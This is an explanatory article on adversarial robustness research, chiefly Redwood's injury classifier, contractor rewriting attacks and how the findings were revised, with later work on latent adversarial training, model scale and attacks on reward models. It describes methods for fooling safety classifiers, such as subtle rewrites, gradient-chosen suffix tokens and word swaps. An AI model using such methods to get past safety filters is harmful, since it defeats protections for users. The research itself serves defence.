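Some of the remaining errors were also debatable. The final classifier missed the line "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could refer to someone who had been injured, ill or drunk.

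### Minutes per failure

The researchers calculated the time per failure by dividing the total time contractors spent rewriting, including unsuccessful attempts, by the number of successful examples. Each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one it was, so differences in skill should not have favoured any classifier much.

Time is a useful measure when a persistent attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, because the success rate would be close to 100% both before and after training, even if training had made attacks much harder. The time also depends on the people, their instructions and their tools. The crowdworkers who attacked film reviews by hand spent about 28 minutes on each, but their task was too different for a direct comparison.

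Ziegler and colleagues call the increase in time significant, based on intervals calculated by resampling the rewriting attempts. Attempts by the same contractor are likely to resemble each other, so treating them as independent may understate the uncertainty. The increase was similar without the tool, which makes it less likely that the doubling was due to chance.

These times also show that the error rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well a classifier resists deliberate attacks. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading randomly chosen outputs would expect to read about 33,000 before finding one that describes an injury. A contractor trying to cause a failure needed about 20 minutes without the tool.

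The word-suggestion tool helped less than an early test suggested. In that test, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. In the larger comparison, the tool sped up the search for failures by about 1.5 times against the baseline and 1.7 times against the final classifier.

Testing examples aimed at one classifier on the others helped show what the training had changed. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so most of its weaknesses were ones that training had not removed.

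### How the researchers revised their conclusions

The paper concluded that training had made the classifier significantly more robust to the kinds of attack used in training, without harming its performance on ordinary text. In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, gave a less favourable assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as the researchers could tell, and it "fell well short" of that goal. Ziegler also expressed regret that the tone of an earlier announcement had given a misleading impression of how much they had achieved.

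One reason was a clear failure found after the paper came out. A member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a story in which a peaceful conversation about walking in a garden leads to "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough for the system to accept it.

The contractors had mostly produced much subtler examples. Their instructions to lower the score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text encouraged them to make the injury hard to recognise. The classifier therefore had little training on obvious injuries in strange surroundings.

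A follow-up check also suggested that the classifier had barely learned from the rewrites. At a threshold of 50%, it would have labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of rewrites as harmless, although 79% of the rewrites in the training data counted as injuries. (The 79% probably includes texts labelled "unsure", since the paper gives 62%.) At the much lower threshold used in the system, the classifier missed few rewrites with injuries, because a score of 3%, for example, leads to rejection at a threshold of 0.2% but not at 50%. Training seems to have raised the classifier's scores for these texts slightly without teaching it to recognise the injuries.

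dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from learning telltale signs of the contractors' rewriting. Many contractors had found simple tactics and used them repeatedly. More frequent retraining might have made those tactics stop working and forced people to find new ones, but the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites with the tool.

This explanation fits the evidence well. If the classifier had learned much more about injuries, its scores on the held-out rewrites should have risen further. But the researchers did not test the explanation directly, for instance by measuring how long a new group of people with different tactics would need to fool the classifier. dmz also says the project doesn't show that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could explain the results.

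In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the exploding-eyes injury when told to go through the text step by step, but not when asked only for an answer. Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, replied that a different model's success was unsurprising because the attacker had written the example for this classifier. It would be more useful to ask how long it would take to find a failure in the other model with the same tools.

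### Training without written attacks

Later researchers reused Redwood's data to test a method that needs no adversarial texts for training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, make harmful changes to the vectors inside the network instead. If $f$ is the part of the network before a chosen layer and $g$ is the rest, training tries to solve

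$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

For each text $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the program looks for the change $\delta_i$ that most increases the error $L$. It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. The size limit $\varepsilon$ applies to changes in the internal vectors, where small changes are easy to define, not to changes in the words.

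Casper and colleagues applied this method to layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa-v3-large, then tested the classifier on Redwood's human-written attacks. The method improved the trade-off between performance on ordinary texts and on attacks by only 1.1% compared with a similar method that changes word embeddings. For image classifiers, they instead compared it with adversarial training on altered input images, and its improvement in robustness to new kinds of attack was 68% greater.

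### Do larger models resist attacks better?

Size alone is not a reliable defence, though a larger model might have learned more from Redwood's examples. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024; conference version 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, built from two families of generative models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. In the main attack, software used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of each text.

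On IMDb reviews, the attack changed the label almost every time for the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time for the largest. But in a spam-detection task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words.

Adversarial training had a larger and more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a classifier, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. This procedure is close to the frequent retraining that dmz recommended, although attacks generated by software are much more predictable than a person's. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given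 level of robustness.

Attackers still had an advantage at every model size in the spam test, since doubling the computation spent on both attack and training would raise the attack's success rate. Their lead shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

The position of the added tokens also mattered. Training on attacks at the end of a text gave larger models good protection when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through, but it did not reliably protect models of any size when the tokens appeared at the beginning. The classifiers had evidently learned something specific to the attack's position, much as Redwood's classifier may have learned the contractors' habits.

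Tamber and colleagues found a similar limit in 2026 with a model that scores chatbot answers. Their software edited a worse answer until it outscored a better one, stopping after 512 steps if it had not succeeded. Like the contractors' minutes, the number of steps shows whether an attack has become harder even when it usually succeeds. The table compares the original model with one trained with a combination of methods.

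| Kind of edit | Attack success, before → after | Average steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% → 62.7% | 98 → 276 |
| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% → 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
| Word swaps suggested by a masked language model | 99.3% → 97.0% | 49 → 83 |

The training included the first two kinds of edit but not the third. Word swaps generated by a masked language model took about 70% more steps after training, but still succeeded almost every time. Xu and colleagues' training against one-word changes also gave little protection against attackers who could change several words.
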